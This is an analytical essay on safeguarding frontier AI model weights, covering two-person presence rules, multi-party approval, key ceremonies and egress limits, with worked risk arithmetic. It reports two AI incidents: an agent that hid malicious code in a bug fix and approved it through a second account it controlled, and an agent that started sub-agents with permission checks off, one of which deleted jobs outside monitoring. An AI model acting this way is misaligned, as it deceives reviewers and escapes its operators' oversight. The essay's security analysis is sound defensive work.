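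More encouragingly, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses, although it is based on 260 double-checked prescriptions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow the procedure. They cite an earlier review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm. They also report that nurses did between about half and nearly all of the checks their hospitals required, and often skipped them when busy, when no colleague was free or when the risk seemed low.

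This evidence applies only partly to theft. A nurse who makes an honest mistake wants the colleague to catch it, while a thief can wait until the partner is tired, block the partner's view or choose a method that looks like normal work. Errors are also common in hospitals, whereas a technician might never see an attempted theft. Both differences suggest that a partner would detect theft less reliably than nurses detect mistakes.

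Other differences favor the presence rule. Some thefts require an act, such as pulling out a healthy drive, that is easier to spot than a wrong number on a syringe. Being watched can also deter a thief from trying, but it can't deter a nurse from a mistake they don't know they are making.

### Could a guard recognize an improper repair?

Suppose a technician replaces a faulty memory module in a server that runs a frontier model. The table shows what different observers could probably notice. Its entries are judgments based on how such a repair works, because there seems to be no public experiment on whether people notice someone tampering with a server.

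| What the technician does wrong | Guard with a checklist | Junior technician | Experienced technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong server | Yes, if the work order identifies it | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps a part that should go for destruction | Yes, by counting parts | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the server running when it should be off | Only if the checklist explains how to tell | Probably | Yes |
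| Fits a listening device under the new module | Unlikely | Perhaps | Probably, with a clear view |
| Installs a part with altered chips or firmware | No | No | No |

A guard is more useful than the table may suggest, because the simplest thefts involve the wrong machine or a missing part. A guard can detect these by comparing numbers and counting parts, which takes no engineering training. But a guard can't judge a technician's explanation when something unexpected happens. If the technician says the server needs an extra adapter, the guard has to accept that explanation or stop a repair that may be legitimate.

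A junior technician can follow more of the work but may not want to challenge a senior colleague. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem among nurses. Senior staff can also influence a junior's check without meaning to. If the senior says, "I'm replacing the module in slot four," the junior will probably look at slot four and confirm the module is there. The check is better if the junior reads the fault report alone, finds the slot and only then compares answers with the senior.

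Inspectors can miss tampering even on objects designed to reveal it. Bunn and Sagan cite tests of 120 types of security seal in common use. The testers defeated every type, in about five minutes on average and with materials from a hardware store, and the usual inspection didn't detect it. In normal use, some sophisticated seals did worse than simple ones. The second person therefore needs a way to confirm that the part going into the server is the one the company checked beforehand.

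### Speaking up

A partner who notices something wrong might not act on it. Between 2002 and 2008, Sharif Mobley did maintenance work at five US nuclear power plants, with unescorted access to parts of them. He called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behavior, but according to Bunn and Sagan, apparently none of them did. Police later arrested him in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He isn't known to have sabotaged any of the plants.

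Managers can also ignore the people who do report. In a study Bunn and Sagan cite, 97 percent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried supervisors or colleagues, but their organizations had not acted. The figure probably makes the warning signs look more useful than they were, since it doesn't show how many harmless employees also worried their colleagues.

Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, is a clearer case because colleagues did complain. Amy Zegart, who studied the attack, says two of them called him a ticking time bomb (*Insider Threats*, a 2017 panel transcript from CISAC, Stanford's security research center). His superiors still gave him good reviews and moved him to another base. The Army was short of psychiatrists, and removing him would have taken a lot of work.

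During a server repair, the partner has much less time than Hasan's colleagues had. The partner needs the authority to stop the repair without first persuading a manager, and needs to know that mistakenly stopping a legitimate repair won't harm their career.

### How likely is it that both are corrupt?

If a company has 20 technicians, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 percent. The chance that exactly one is corrupt is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5 percent. That leaves a 1.7 percent chance that at least two are.

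If corrupt technicians can find each other and arrange to work together, a presence rule reduces the company's risk from 18.2 to 1.7 percent, or about elevenfold. This assumes the rule stops every corrupt technician who has no accomplice, which is optimistic given what is known about attention.

Random pairing helps more on any single visit than over many visits. One technician chosen at random has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, while the chance that both members of a random pair are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent, which is a hundred times lower. But if two of the 20 technicians are corrupt and know about each other, they have a 1 in 190 chance of being paired on each visit, because there are 190 possible pairs. Over 100 visits, they have about a 41 percent chance of working together at least once. Random pairing makes them wait and prevents them from choosing the date or the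 machine, but a patient intelligence service might accept that.

Staff who can influence the schedule can arrange to be on duty together. In 1984, two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards shot her. One was her favorite, who had protected her for years, and the other had recently joined. Sagan said on the Stanford panel that they had conspired to be on duty at the same time. Security officials had suggested moving Sikh guards away from her after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, but she refused for political reasons. The officer in charge had been preparing for an attack from outside.

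The arithmetic also holds only if one technician's corruption is unrelated to the other's. The chance that both are corrupt is the chance that the first is, multiplied by the chance that the second is if the first is. If an intelligence service that recruits one technician has a 10 percent chance of recruiting the partner, the risk for a random pair rises from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. If their employer orders both to steal, that 10 percent chance becomes close to 100 percent.

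The Northern Bank robbery in Belfast in 2004 shows how attackers can coerce two people at once. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, so the thieves took both their families hostage and forced the managers to help. The thieves escaped with about £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

A shared employer can corrupt a whole team without any threats. Before the 2012 break-in, the contractor Wackenhut provided the guards at Y-12 and received bonuses partly based on how well they repelled mock attacks. Managers told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. Some participants said the guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded hits on them. Another Wackenhut guard would not have been an independent witness, because that person would have had the same managers and might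 have shared in the bonuses.

Many security planners underestimate cooperation between insiders. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody considered a group of insiders a highly credible threat. Yet about 10 percent of the crimes in one database they cite were insider conspiracies. A two-person rule could raise that share because thieves would need an accomplice, or it could reduce the number of crimes because most would-be thieves would never find one.

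Honest people can also make the same mistake. In one software experiment, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Each version was extremely reliable, but in a million tests, several failed on the same input much more often than independent mistakes would explain. Two technicians who learned from the same manual may overlook the same trick.

### When poor detection still deters

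A partner can prevent theft even if they miss most improper steps. Suppose the partner notices an improper step one time in three, about as often as the nurse pairs noticed planted errors. A thief who needs one visit has a 67 percent chance of going unnoticed. A thief who needs three visits has only about a 30 percent chance, if the partner is equally alert each time. Many employees would not risk prison on those odds, but a foreign agent with a flight booked for that evening might.

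The case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, shows that the expectation of getting caught can matter. The US Justice Department concluded that he began spying partly because of "a conviction that he could 'get away with it'" (quoted in Bunn and Sagan). He had several other motives, including money, so a colleague at his side might not have stopped him. But he searched the FBI's database for signs that anyone suspected him, which suggests that he kept weighing the risk.

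This benefit disappears if staff know that the second person doesn't pay attention. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, staff turned off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work next door kept setting it off. Any employee who wanted to steal nuclear material knew which day to choose. Technicians would also quickly learn which colleague looks at a phone during repairs.

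Bunn notes that people who handle nuclear weapons routinely work under a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. This practice is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it doesn't show how many thefts the rule has prevented or how often partners have missed something.

### How to choose and prepare the pair

The company should draw the pair at random shortly before each visit, and neither technician should be able to swap shifts without approval from someone outside the team. This works best with a large pool. If only four people are qualified to watch a repair, they can form only six pairs, and two corrupt members will work together on one visit in six on average. A company that requires great expertise may therefore have predictable pairs. It can enlarge the pool by training more people to watch a few specific repairs, which takes less skill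 than carrying them out.

Pairing people from two employers guards against a theft ordered by one employer, and it also helps against employees acting on their own. If 10 of the 20 technicians work for the AI company and 10 for the data center provider, and every pair includes one of each, two thieves from the same employer are never paired. The chance that both groups contain someone corrupt is 0.9 percent, about half the 1.7 percent chance that a mixed pool contains at least two corrupt people. If the company runs its own building, it can at least pair people who report to different managers. The observer's pay should not depend on finishing the repair quickly.

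The observer needs a written description of the task, preferably from someone other than the technician. For the memory replacement, it would list the server's number, the faulty slot, the serial numbers of the old and new parts, the permitted tools, and whether the machine must be off. The observer should find the server and the slot before the technician points them out. During the repair, the observer compares each step with the description and stops the work if something isn't in it. Afterward, the observer counts the parts and stays with the old module until it reaches the person responsible for destroying it.

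In Sydney, double-checks occupied the second nurse for an average of 6.4 minutes, which the researchers estimated would cost the hospital about A$2.7 million a year. A server repair would occupy an observer for much longer. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to make them practical. In a data center, that would mean assigning the most qualified observers when someone opens a machine with readable weights or keys, and a simpler escort for work on lights or cooling pipes.

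A company can test its observers by planting mistakes, as the researchers did with nurses. It might send a replacement part with the wrong serial number, or ask a technician to bring out a tool that isn't on the list, and record how often the observer stops the work. The server should hold no real weights during the test. People outside the team should design the test and keep the date secret, because a team that knows the details in advance can prepare, as the guards at Y-12 did.

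## How should the rule be joined to multi-party authorization in software?

The two controls should check each other. Nobody should enter the machine room without approval in the software, and the software should refuse the most dangerous commands unless people give them at a console inside that room. Afterwards, someone who took no part in the visit should compare the records from both controls.

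A company that uses only one of the two controls leaves an easy way around it, through either a remote login or the hardware.

### From a request to expired access

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) sets out the basic design for AI companies under the name "two-party control". Anthropic wanted it on every system that a company uses to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. A request goes through four steps:

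1. **No standing access.** On an ordinary day, no employee's account can reach the critical systems. A thief who steals a password gets an account that can't yet open anything important.
2. **A request with a reason.** An engineer who needs access asks for it and gives a business justification, such as moving a checkpoint to a new storage system.
3. **A colleague's approval.** A coworker reads the request and grants or refuses it.
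4. **Expiry.** The access lasts for a limited time and then ends, even if the engineer forgets to give it up.

The first and last steps may do as much good as the approval. Suppose 20 engineers each need access for two hours a week. If their access is permanent, a thief could use a stolen account to reach the weights during any of 175,200 account-hours a year. If access expires after each use, the total falls to 2,080 hours, or about 1 percent. At other times the thief has to request access, and a colleague might ask the engineer about the request.

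Anthropic argued that large technology companies already used multi-party authorization widely and that even small AI companies could afford it. It also warned that the control depends on the rest of a company's security. An intruder can attack the approval software like any other program.

### What Anthropic says it runs now

By May 2025, Anthropic said it had automated the process for its most capable models. Any employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Permission expires automatically. Anthropic claimed only that this makes one compromised account "less likely" to expose the weights, which seems a fair description.

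The control was still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic's risk report listed it among ten notable security controls and described it as covering weights "and other sensitive resources". Anthropic removed some of the details from the public version. Two of the other controls make approvals harder to abuse. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, and systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

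Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, again lists two-party approval for weight access among its ten controls, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether two-party approval has exceptions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving the 2025 protections but adds that "specifics may change". Its summary of those protections refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls" without naming them. Anthropic could therefore replace two-party approval with something it considered at least as strong and still comply with the policy.

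None of the ten controls limits who may stand beside a server or requires a second person to be there. Physical attacks are one of the six categories in Anthropic's threat model, so Anthropic may have physical controls that it didn't consider notable enough to list. In 2025, Anthropic described layered security, monitoring and guest management at its offices. It also required the partners who run its models to have equivalent protections, including multi-party code review, insider threat protections and approval controls for model deployments. A cloud provider could meet all these requirements and still let a technician open a server alone.

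Anthropic's descriptions of two-party control also omit how long access lasts, who may approve it and how often approvers refuse. The refusal rate would be especially useful, because a rate of zero would mean that either every request is sound or nobody is really checking.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says its redactions are partly meant to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. But Anthropic shares the full roadmap with all full-time employees, so the redactions don't hide those details from a dishonest employee. At SL4, RAND recommends that companies also run several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see.

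### RAND's rules for approvals

RAND also rules out standing access from SL3 upward, but it distinguishes between several kinds of action that might need approval.

Requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code matters because code that handles the weights can also leak them. An engineer who isn't allowed to copy the weights could write a small change that makes the company's own servers send them out a little at a time. RAND also requires security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect, and accepts that this may cause significant delay.

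The rules for copying the full weights are stricter. A senior executive must be among the approvers, each approval covers a fixed number of copies, and every copy must stay inside the access control system. An approval to set up one new data center therefore can't also cover an extra copy for a researcher's convenience.

At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that controls access to the weights and approving and submitting it. During that time, several people can see the change and block it if it looks malicious.

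RAND designed the delay to guard against an attacker who has broken into several employees' devices. Without it, the attacker could propose a change from one laptop at 11 p.m. and approve it from another five minutes later. The laptops' real owners might not notice until the next morning, when the weights could already be gone. With the delay, the change stays visible for a full day before it takes effect, so someone has time to notice it.

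Twenty-four hours may be too short. A change proposed on Friday night could go through on Saturday night before anyone opens a work computer. A company could count only working hours, or assign someone to read pending changes every day. It should also send notices to people outside the team that proposed the change, since the attacker may control the devices of everyone on that team.

The delay suits code changes better than everyday access. A researcher who needs to examine a fault in a training run can't wait until the next day each time, and a company that insisted on the delay would soon face pressure to make exceptions.

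### How approval systems fail

An approval shows only that someone's account and device were used. If the device is compromised, its owner may know nothing about the approval. Physical security keys help because a thief who has only the password can't log in. They help less if the attacker already controls the laptop and waits for its owner to log in. The LastPass attackers similarly waited for an employee to type a password on an infected computer.

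The requester should not choose the approver. Suppose an attacker controls the devices of 5 out of 100 employees who may approve requests. If the attacker can name the approver, two of those devices are enough to make and approve a request. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 99 employees, the request has a 4 percent chance of reaching another compromised device. Repeated attempts would give the attacker about an even chance of success after 17 requests, but most of those requests would reach employees whose devices are not compromised, and they might report them.

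Two accounts may also belong to one actor. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a test with safeguards removed and access to the live internet. According to ai.rud.is, one AI agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. This would be harder inside a company that issues accounts and security keys in person than on a public coding site, where anyone can open an account. Companies should therefore check that an approval comes from a second person, not just a second account.

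**Emergency access.** Almost every operator wants a way to skip approvals when a service fails at night and the approvers are asleep. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass multi-party authorization for security-relevant code, whether by forcing a change through, opening files outside the normal tools, or exploiting a flaw. At SL5, it also bars any alternative way to recover a lost key. This removes an attractive target for attackers, but a company that loses the key permanently loses whatever it encrypts.

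Most companies below SL5 will probably keep some emergency route, but they can make it less dangerous by limiting what it allows. It could let two people on call shut a server down or return it to an earlier approved version of its software, but not read or export the weights. Every use should alert people who aren't working on the fault, and one of them should review it the next day. An attacker would then gain much less from an outage, even a deliberate one.

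In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so it evidently had some. An incident in its August 2026 report, recounted by ai.rud.is, illustrates why they matter. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring didn't cover the agents it started, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

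Approvers who receive many similar requests may stop reading them, and the company may then let software approve the routine ones. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and small updates to changes that reviewers had already approved. This leaves people more time for difficult cases, but a thief will try to make a request look routine. For example, they could get a harmless change approved and then add the harmful part as a small update.

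An AI reviewer shouldn't count as one of the two approvers for anything that touches the weights. It may miss its own mistakes if the same model wrote the code, and text hidden in the change might mislead it. The company can use an AI model as an extra reviewer that can stop a change but can't approve one.

Whoever maintains the approval system may be able to add an approver, lower the number required from two to one, or delete the record afterwards. Changes to the approval rules therefore need approval from people who don't administer the system. At SL4, RAND also wants records that nobody can edit. The servers send them through a one-way connection to a separate network, so even an administrator with full control of the servers can't change records already sent.

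No single setting should turn off both a control and the records that would show it is off. For almost a year, until April 2026, Anthropic failed to apply its biological weapons filters to traffic from the vendors who provide human feedback. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged.

Senior staff are a harder problem, because an approver may not feel free to refuse them. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, companies should restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This recommendation covers people who might get around the rules on how a company uses its models, and Anthropic says it can't commit by itself to the industry-wide recommendations. RAND advises companies to give employees an outside contact, such as the FBI, in case they suspect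 a senior official of illegitimate access to the weights.

### What each control can borrow from the other

A person holding a server's hardware can open files directly and skip the approval tools, which is in effect the kind of bypass that RAND warns about. Encryption can close much of this gap if the key system releases a drive's key only after an approval, so that a thief who takes the drive still needs that approval. Once a server has loaded the weights, however, the company has to rely on control over the room to keep out an attacker with the equipment used in the 2025 memory attacks.

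A company can also use the guarded room to protect its software, by configuring its systems to accept certain commands only from a console in that room, after two people have each inserted a physical security key, which software can't do. A remote attacker with stolen passwords would then still need people in the room. Anthropic's rule on approved network locations is a weaker version of this, because an attacker who controls a computer inside an approved location can still send commands from it.

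This would be too slow for daily research. It suits a few rare actions, such as exporting a full copy of the weights, changing the list of approvers or turning off the logs.

Connecting the two controls also creates a new risk. If the approval system can open the door by itself, an attacker who takes over that system can open it too, and the two controls are no longer independent layers of security in RAND's sense. The guard should have a separate way to confirm the visit, such as calling the approver on a known number. The door should also enforce the two-person requirement by itself, so that no message from the approval system can let one person in alone.

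Someone other than the people entering should approve each visit. Two dishonest technicians would then have to recruit or deceive a third person instead of approving their own visit. Requiring a separate approver also satisfies RAND's SL4 requirement that no pair can reach the machines without further approval.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numbers computers use to find each other, has used a combination of this kind since 2010. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged a DNS answer, and the chain of signatures starts with a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates the system, uses this key only at formal meetings called key ceremonies.

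The key stays inside hardware security modules at two guarded sites in the United States. At each site, one safe holds the modules and another holds the smart cards that activate them, and different employees open the two safes. The cards are in locked boxes, and trusted members of the internet community from outside ICANN hold the keys to those boxes. Under the 2010 design, each site had seven of these community members, and at least three had to take part. Everyone follows a written script in front of witnesses and cameras.

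A remote intruder can't reach the module because it isn't connected to a network. An employee who opens one safe gets either the module or the locked boxes of cards, but not both. Three dishonest card holders could provide enough cards, but they can't enter the room or open the safes without the staff. The people present also have a clear job, since they can compare each action with the script.

This works partly because ICANN rarely needs the root key. At each ceremony, ICANN uses the root key to sign a batch of working keys, and another organization uses those to sign the daily data. The working keys must always be available, so they are used without a ceremony. Model weights in a public service are more like the working keys than the root key because they must always be available too.

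An AI company could still hold ceremonies for a few rare operations. The best candidates are using the master key for its backups, using the key that signs the software allowed to run beside the weights, and changing the approval system.

### Splitting a key among several people

Any three of the seven card holders form a quorum, which is a "k of n" rule with k = 3 and n = 7. A company can also divide a key mathematically among n people, so that any k of them can reconstruct it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

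Suppose the secret is the number 9, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The company picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line 9 + 5x. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line has the values 14, 19 and 24. The company divides each value by 13 and keeps only the remainders, 1, 6 and 11. Each person gets one remainder and its x value.

If the first and third people meet, they can work out that the line rises from 1 to 11 in two steps, or by 5 per step. The line's value one step before the first position is therefore 1 − 5 = −4, and adding 13 gives the secret, 9. The first person alone knows only that the line's value is 1 at the first position. A line through that point could start at any number from 0 to 12, so this person knows no more about the secret than a stranger does. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers, and use curves instead of lines when they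 require more than two people.

A quorum protects against loss as well as theft. If any three of seven shares can recover the key, two corrupt holders can't recover it, and the company still can if four holders lose their shares. If each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of being unreachable on a given day, at least three will be reachable 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for all seven.

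The method is much less useful for the weights themselves because each share is as large as the secret. Shares of a 32-byte key fit easily on a card, but splitting a one-terabyte model among seven people would produce seven terabytes of shares.

The bigger problem is that a company has to reassemble the secret to use it. A hardware security module can do this inside its case and sign something without revealing the key. But a model that answers customers needs its weights in memory all day, across many machines, and whoever can read that memory doesn't need the quorum. The company also can't gather three people each time one of thousands of servers restarts. It will probably let software release the key to any machine that passes its checks, so a thief who can fool those checks doesn't need the key holders.

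Split keys therefore protect weights in storage much better than weights in use. They are a good choice for an encrypted backup that the company hopes never to open.

### Replacing a failed drive

Suppose drive 14 fails in a storage server that holds encrypted copies of a frontier model's weights. Replacing a drive is routine, so a thief could use the job as cover. The steps below are one way to combine the two-person rule with multi-party authorization in software.

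Monitoring software detects the fault and opens a ticket listing the server number, slot and drive serial number. Technicians can't open such a ticket by hand. This stops someone who invents a fault to get into the room, but not someone who has caused a real one.

To approve a visit, someone who won't take part in it confirms the fault in the monitoring system rather than relying on the ticket. This catches false work orders, including any written by an AI agent. Large storage systems usually keep enough spare data to survive a failed drive, so the approver can schedule the work for the next day at the earliest, which prevents two dishonest technicians from choosing the hour of their visit. The system then picks the two technicians.

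Before anyone enters to work on a server with a failed drive, the system deletes that drive's key, if each drive has its own, and blocks remote logins to the server until the work is over. Blocking logins keeps out a remote accomplice, whose help a technician might need for an attack like TEE.fail.

The door opens only during the approved hour and only for the two named people together. The guard confirms the visit with the approver by phone and records the serial number of the new drive, which comes from stock the company has already checked. This step catches a lone visitor, a last-minute substitute and a replacement drive from outside that stock.

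During the work, the observer finds the slot independently and watches the exchange. A technician swapping a drive has no reason to open the case or plug in a cable, so even an observer with little training can recognize either as a reason to stop. The observer would also catch the removal of a second drive, but can't see altered firmware inside the replacement drive.

**Destruction.** A failed drive may still hold readable data, and the company may be unable to wipe it because it no longer responds to commands. Both people take the drive to an on-site shredder, where a third person compares its serial number with the ticket. The serial number check catches a technician who keeps the failed drive and hands over another. The company also has to turn down any warranty that requires returning failed drives to the manufacturer.

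**The comparison of records.** The next day, someone who had no part in the job compares the records from each system. They might find the following:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Ticket and approval | Replace drive 14 between 1 and 2 p.m. |
| Door | Two named people enter at 1:08 and leave at 1:47 |
| Server | Drive 14 removed at 1:19. Drive 9 removed at 1:24 and returned at 1:31 |
| Destruction | One drive, with the serial number on the ticket |

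Three of the four records look normal, but the server's record shows that drive 9, which had nothing wrong with it, was out of its slot for seven minutes. That is long enough to copy a terabyte at 2.5 gigabytes per second, a rate fast drives can sustain. The technician may have pulled the wrong drive and put it back. However, an honest observer should have reported it, so the company has to consider the possibility that both the technician and the observer were involved.

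This comparison is the step most likely to catch two people colluding in the room, because they don't control the server's record. It only works if the server has already sent that record somewhere neither of them can edit it. It also comes too late to stop the copying. The company can still limit the damage by encrypting the remaining data with a new key and destroying the old one, which makes the stolen copy unreadable unless the thieves already have the old key.

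All this is a lot of work for one drive. If a site has 10,000 drives and 1 percent fail each year, it needs about two replacements a week. A company with enough redundant copies of its data could leave failed drives in place and replace them all in one weekly visit, which would cost less and give a thief fewer occasions to enter the room.

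## How much does the rule lower the total risk of theft?

A two-person presence rule lowers the total risk of theft only slightly if a company's network is easy to break into. If the company has already blocked most ways to steal the weights remotely, the same rule might remove nearly half of the remaining risk. Nobody has measured either effect, so the risk percentages below are assumptions chosen to show how the risks combine, not estimates for a real company.

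### How the risks combine

A thief needs only one route that works. RAND says that different kinds of attack "can often act as independent paths" to the weights, so a company can defend most of them well and still lose the model through one it neglected. The weights stay safe only if every route fails, which gives a simple formula:

total risk = 1 − (1 − remote risk) × (1 − on-site risk) × (1 − other risk)

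The on-site risk here is the chance that one insider steals the weights while alone with the machines. The other risk is the chance of theft by any other route, such as tampered supplies or two insiders working together.

Suppose that over a year the remote risk is 20 percent, the on-site risk 2 percent and the other risk 3 percent. The chance that all three routes fail is 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 76.0 percent, so the total risk is 24.0 percent. If a presence rule cuts the on-site risk by nine-tenths, to 0.2 percent, the total risk falls to 22.6 percent, which is about 6 percent lower than before.

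Suppose a second company has reduced its remote and other risks to 1 percent each. Its total risk is 4.0 percent without the rule and 2.2 percent with it, so the same cut removes about 45 percent of the total.

The rule lowers the total risk of theft by similar amounts at the two companies: 1.4 percentage points at the first and 1.8 at the second. It makes a difference only when every other route has failed, because otherwise the thief already has the weights. Every other route fails 78 percent of the time at the first company and 98 percent at the second. The relative reduction is much larger at the second company because its risk from other routes is so low.

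A nine-tenths cut is optimistic, since one partner may miss what the other does, or both may be corrupt. If the rule only halves the on-site risk, the total risk falls from 24.0 to 23.2 percent at the first company and from 4.0 to 3.0 percent at the second. The result depends just as much on how high the on-site risk was before the rule. If it was only 0.2 percent, even a nine-tenths cut would lower the second company's total risk by less than 0.2 percentage points.

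The formula also treats the routes as separate, although a real plan may combine them. For example, an outside hacker might need a technician to plug in a device. If the plan works only when the technician is alone, it belongs under on-site risk, and a company that counts it as remote will underestimate how much the rule can reduce the risk of theft.

### When attackers change routes

If the rule blocks one method of theft, an attacker may try another. The roughly 100 people in RAND's standard state operation have experience in hacking, recruiting spies and physical operations, so they aren't limited to one method. For the strongest attackers, RAND gives bribery and social engineering the same top score against a company with basic security, so blocking only one of them may not greatly reduce their chances of success.

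Securing the network can therefore raise the on-site risk. Suppose the second company's success against hackers leads some of them to recruit its technicians instead, and its on-site risk rises from 2 to 6 percent. Its total risk is then 7.9 percent instead of 4.0. A presence rule that still stops nine-tenths of lone insiders would cut the total to 2.6 percent, a reduction of about two-thirds. The rule would also help preserve the benefit of the company's network security, which attackers could otherwise partly undo by recruiting insiders.

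The presence rule can also lead some attackers to target suppliers or recruit pairs of insiders instead. If this raises the risk of theft by other routes from 1 to 2 percent, the total risk falls to 3.2 percent instead of 2.2, and more than half of the expected reduction is lost.

Not every thief can switch in this way. A technician with a grievance probably can't break into the network from home, and a criminal group may choose an easier company. Switching matters most with states, and the threat from states is also why RAND and the SL5 Task Force proposed supervised access.

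AI companies already expect outsiders to approach their staff in person. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI's security training includes a scenario in which a spy befriends an employee at a playground, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and noted that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

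If the allegations are true, an AI company's own engineer was willing to plant a device on its premises. But they aren't evidence that anyone tried to steal weights, or that better network security drove the recorder's owner to act in person. A presence rule limited to the server hall would not have covered the conference room.

### What egress limits do

The egress limit is probably the presence rule's main competitor for money and effort. It caps how much data may leave the weights' environment in a given period. The cap works because weights are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, an attacker can't have taken more than 10 GB, however they broke in.

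The cap on outgoing data therefore doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. Even if a company misses a stolen password, an unknown software flaw and a compromised management controller, the thief still has to send the weights out through the same capped connection. RAND's hardware-enforced limit at SL4 could consist of low-capacity cables, so that an intruder can't remove it by changing a setting.

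The table shows how long moving a one-terabyte model would take if the thief used the entire allowance. RAND's SL3 figure applies to a server on which researchers may run any code near the weights. The smaller sizes assume that the original model stores each weight in 16 bits.

| Amount to move | Open 10-gigabit link | SL3 example: 400 KB an hour | SL4 example: 5% of the weights a year | SL5 cap: 50 GB a month |
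|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 TB | 13 minutes | 285 years | 20 years | 20 months |
| Four bits per weight, 250 GB | 3 minutes | 71 years | 5 years | 5 months |
| A tenth of full size, 100 GB | 80 seconds | 29 years | 2 years | 2 months |
| After 16-fold compression, 62.5 GB | 50 seconds | 18 years | 15 months | 38 days |

The 400 KB cap allows about 889 bits per second. RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, so the cap is less restrictive for researchers than it sounds.

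RAND's 50 GB cap at SL5 covers more than its SL4 cap because it applies to everything that leaves the isolated network in any form, including drives and paper documents. A company at SL5 must also meet the SL4 requirements, so the tighter SL4 network limit presumably still applies.

The lower rows matter because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found in tests on small models that weights may compress 16-fold or more, and estimated that this could shorten a network theft from months to days. RAND's advice to plan for the theft of only a tenth of the model may therefore not be excessive.

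A slow theft also gives the company more time to notice. If the company has a 1 percent chance of detecting the thief each day, a thief who needs 20 months has a 0.2 percent chance of finishing undetected. If compression shortens the theft to five months, that chance rises to 22 percent, and at 38 days it is 68 percent. An egress limit that a company set for the full model may therefore give much less protection than it appears to.

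### Why experts disagree about egress limits

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting output. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would not significantly limit legitimate use. Others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

The disagreement may arise partly because companies keep weights in different places. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of five percent a year allows 50 GB, or about 137 MB a day. That is enough to send roughly 23,000 customers an average of 1,000 words each (about 6,000 bytes), or to send 137 one-megabyte images. A popular chatbot would exceed the limit within minutes, but a storage system for backups may need to send out almost nothing.

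A company that serves the public can loosen its limit on outgoing data, but it can't block all of that data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) notes that any such server has to produce responses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing those responses before sending them. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so the company could then set a tighter limit without cutting off its customers.

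Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" egress controls, which limit the data leaving its internal systems. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone may be taking weights. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data left its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

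None of these network limits slows down a thief who carries out a drive. That may take less than the 13 minutes needed to send the same data over an open link. RAND's SL5 cap includes data carried out on physical media, but only people and searches can enforce that part.

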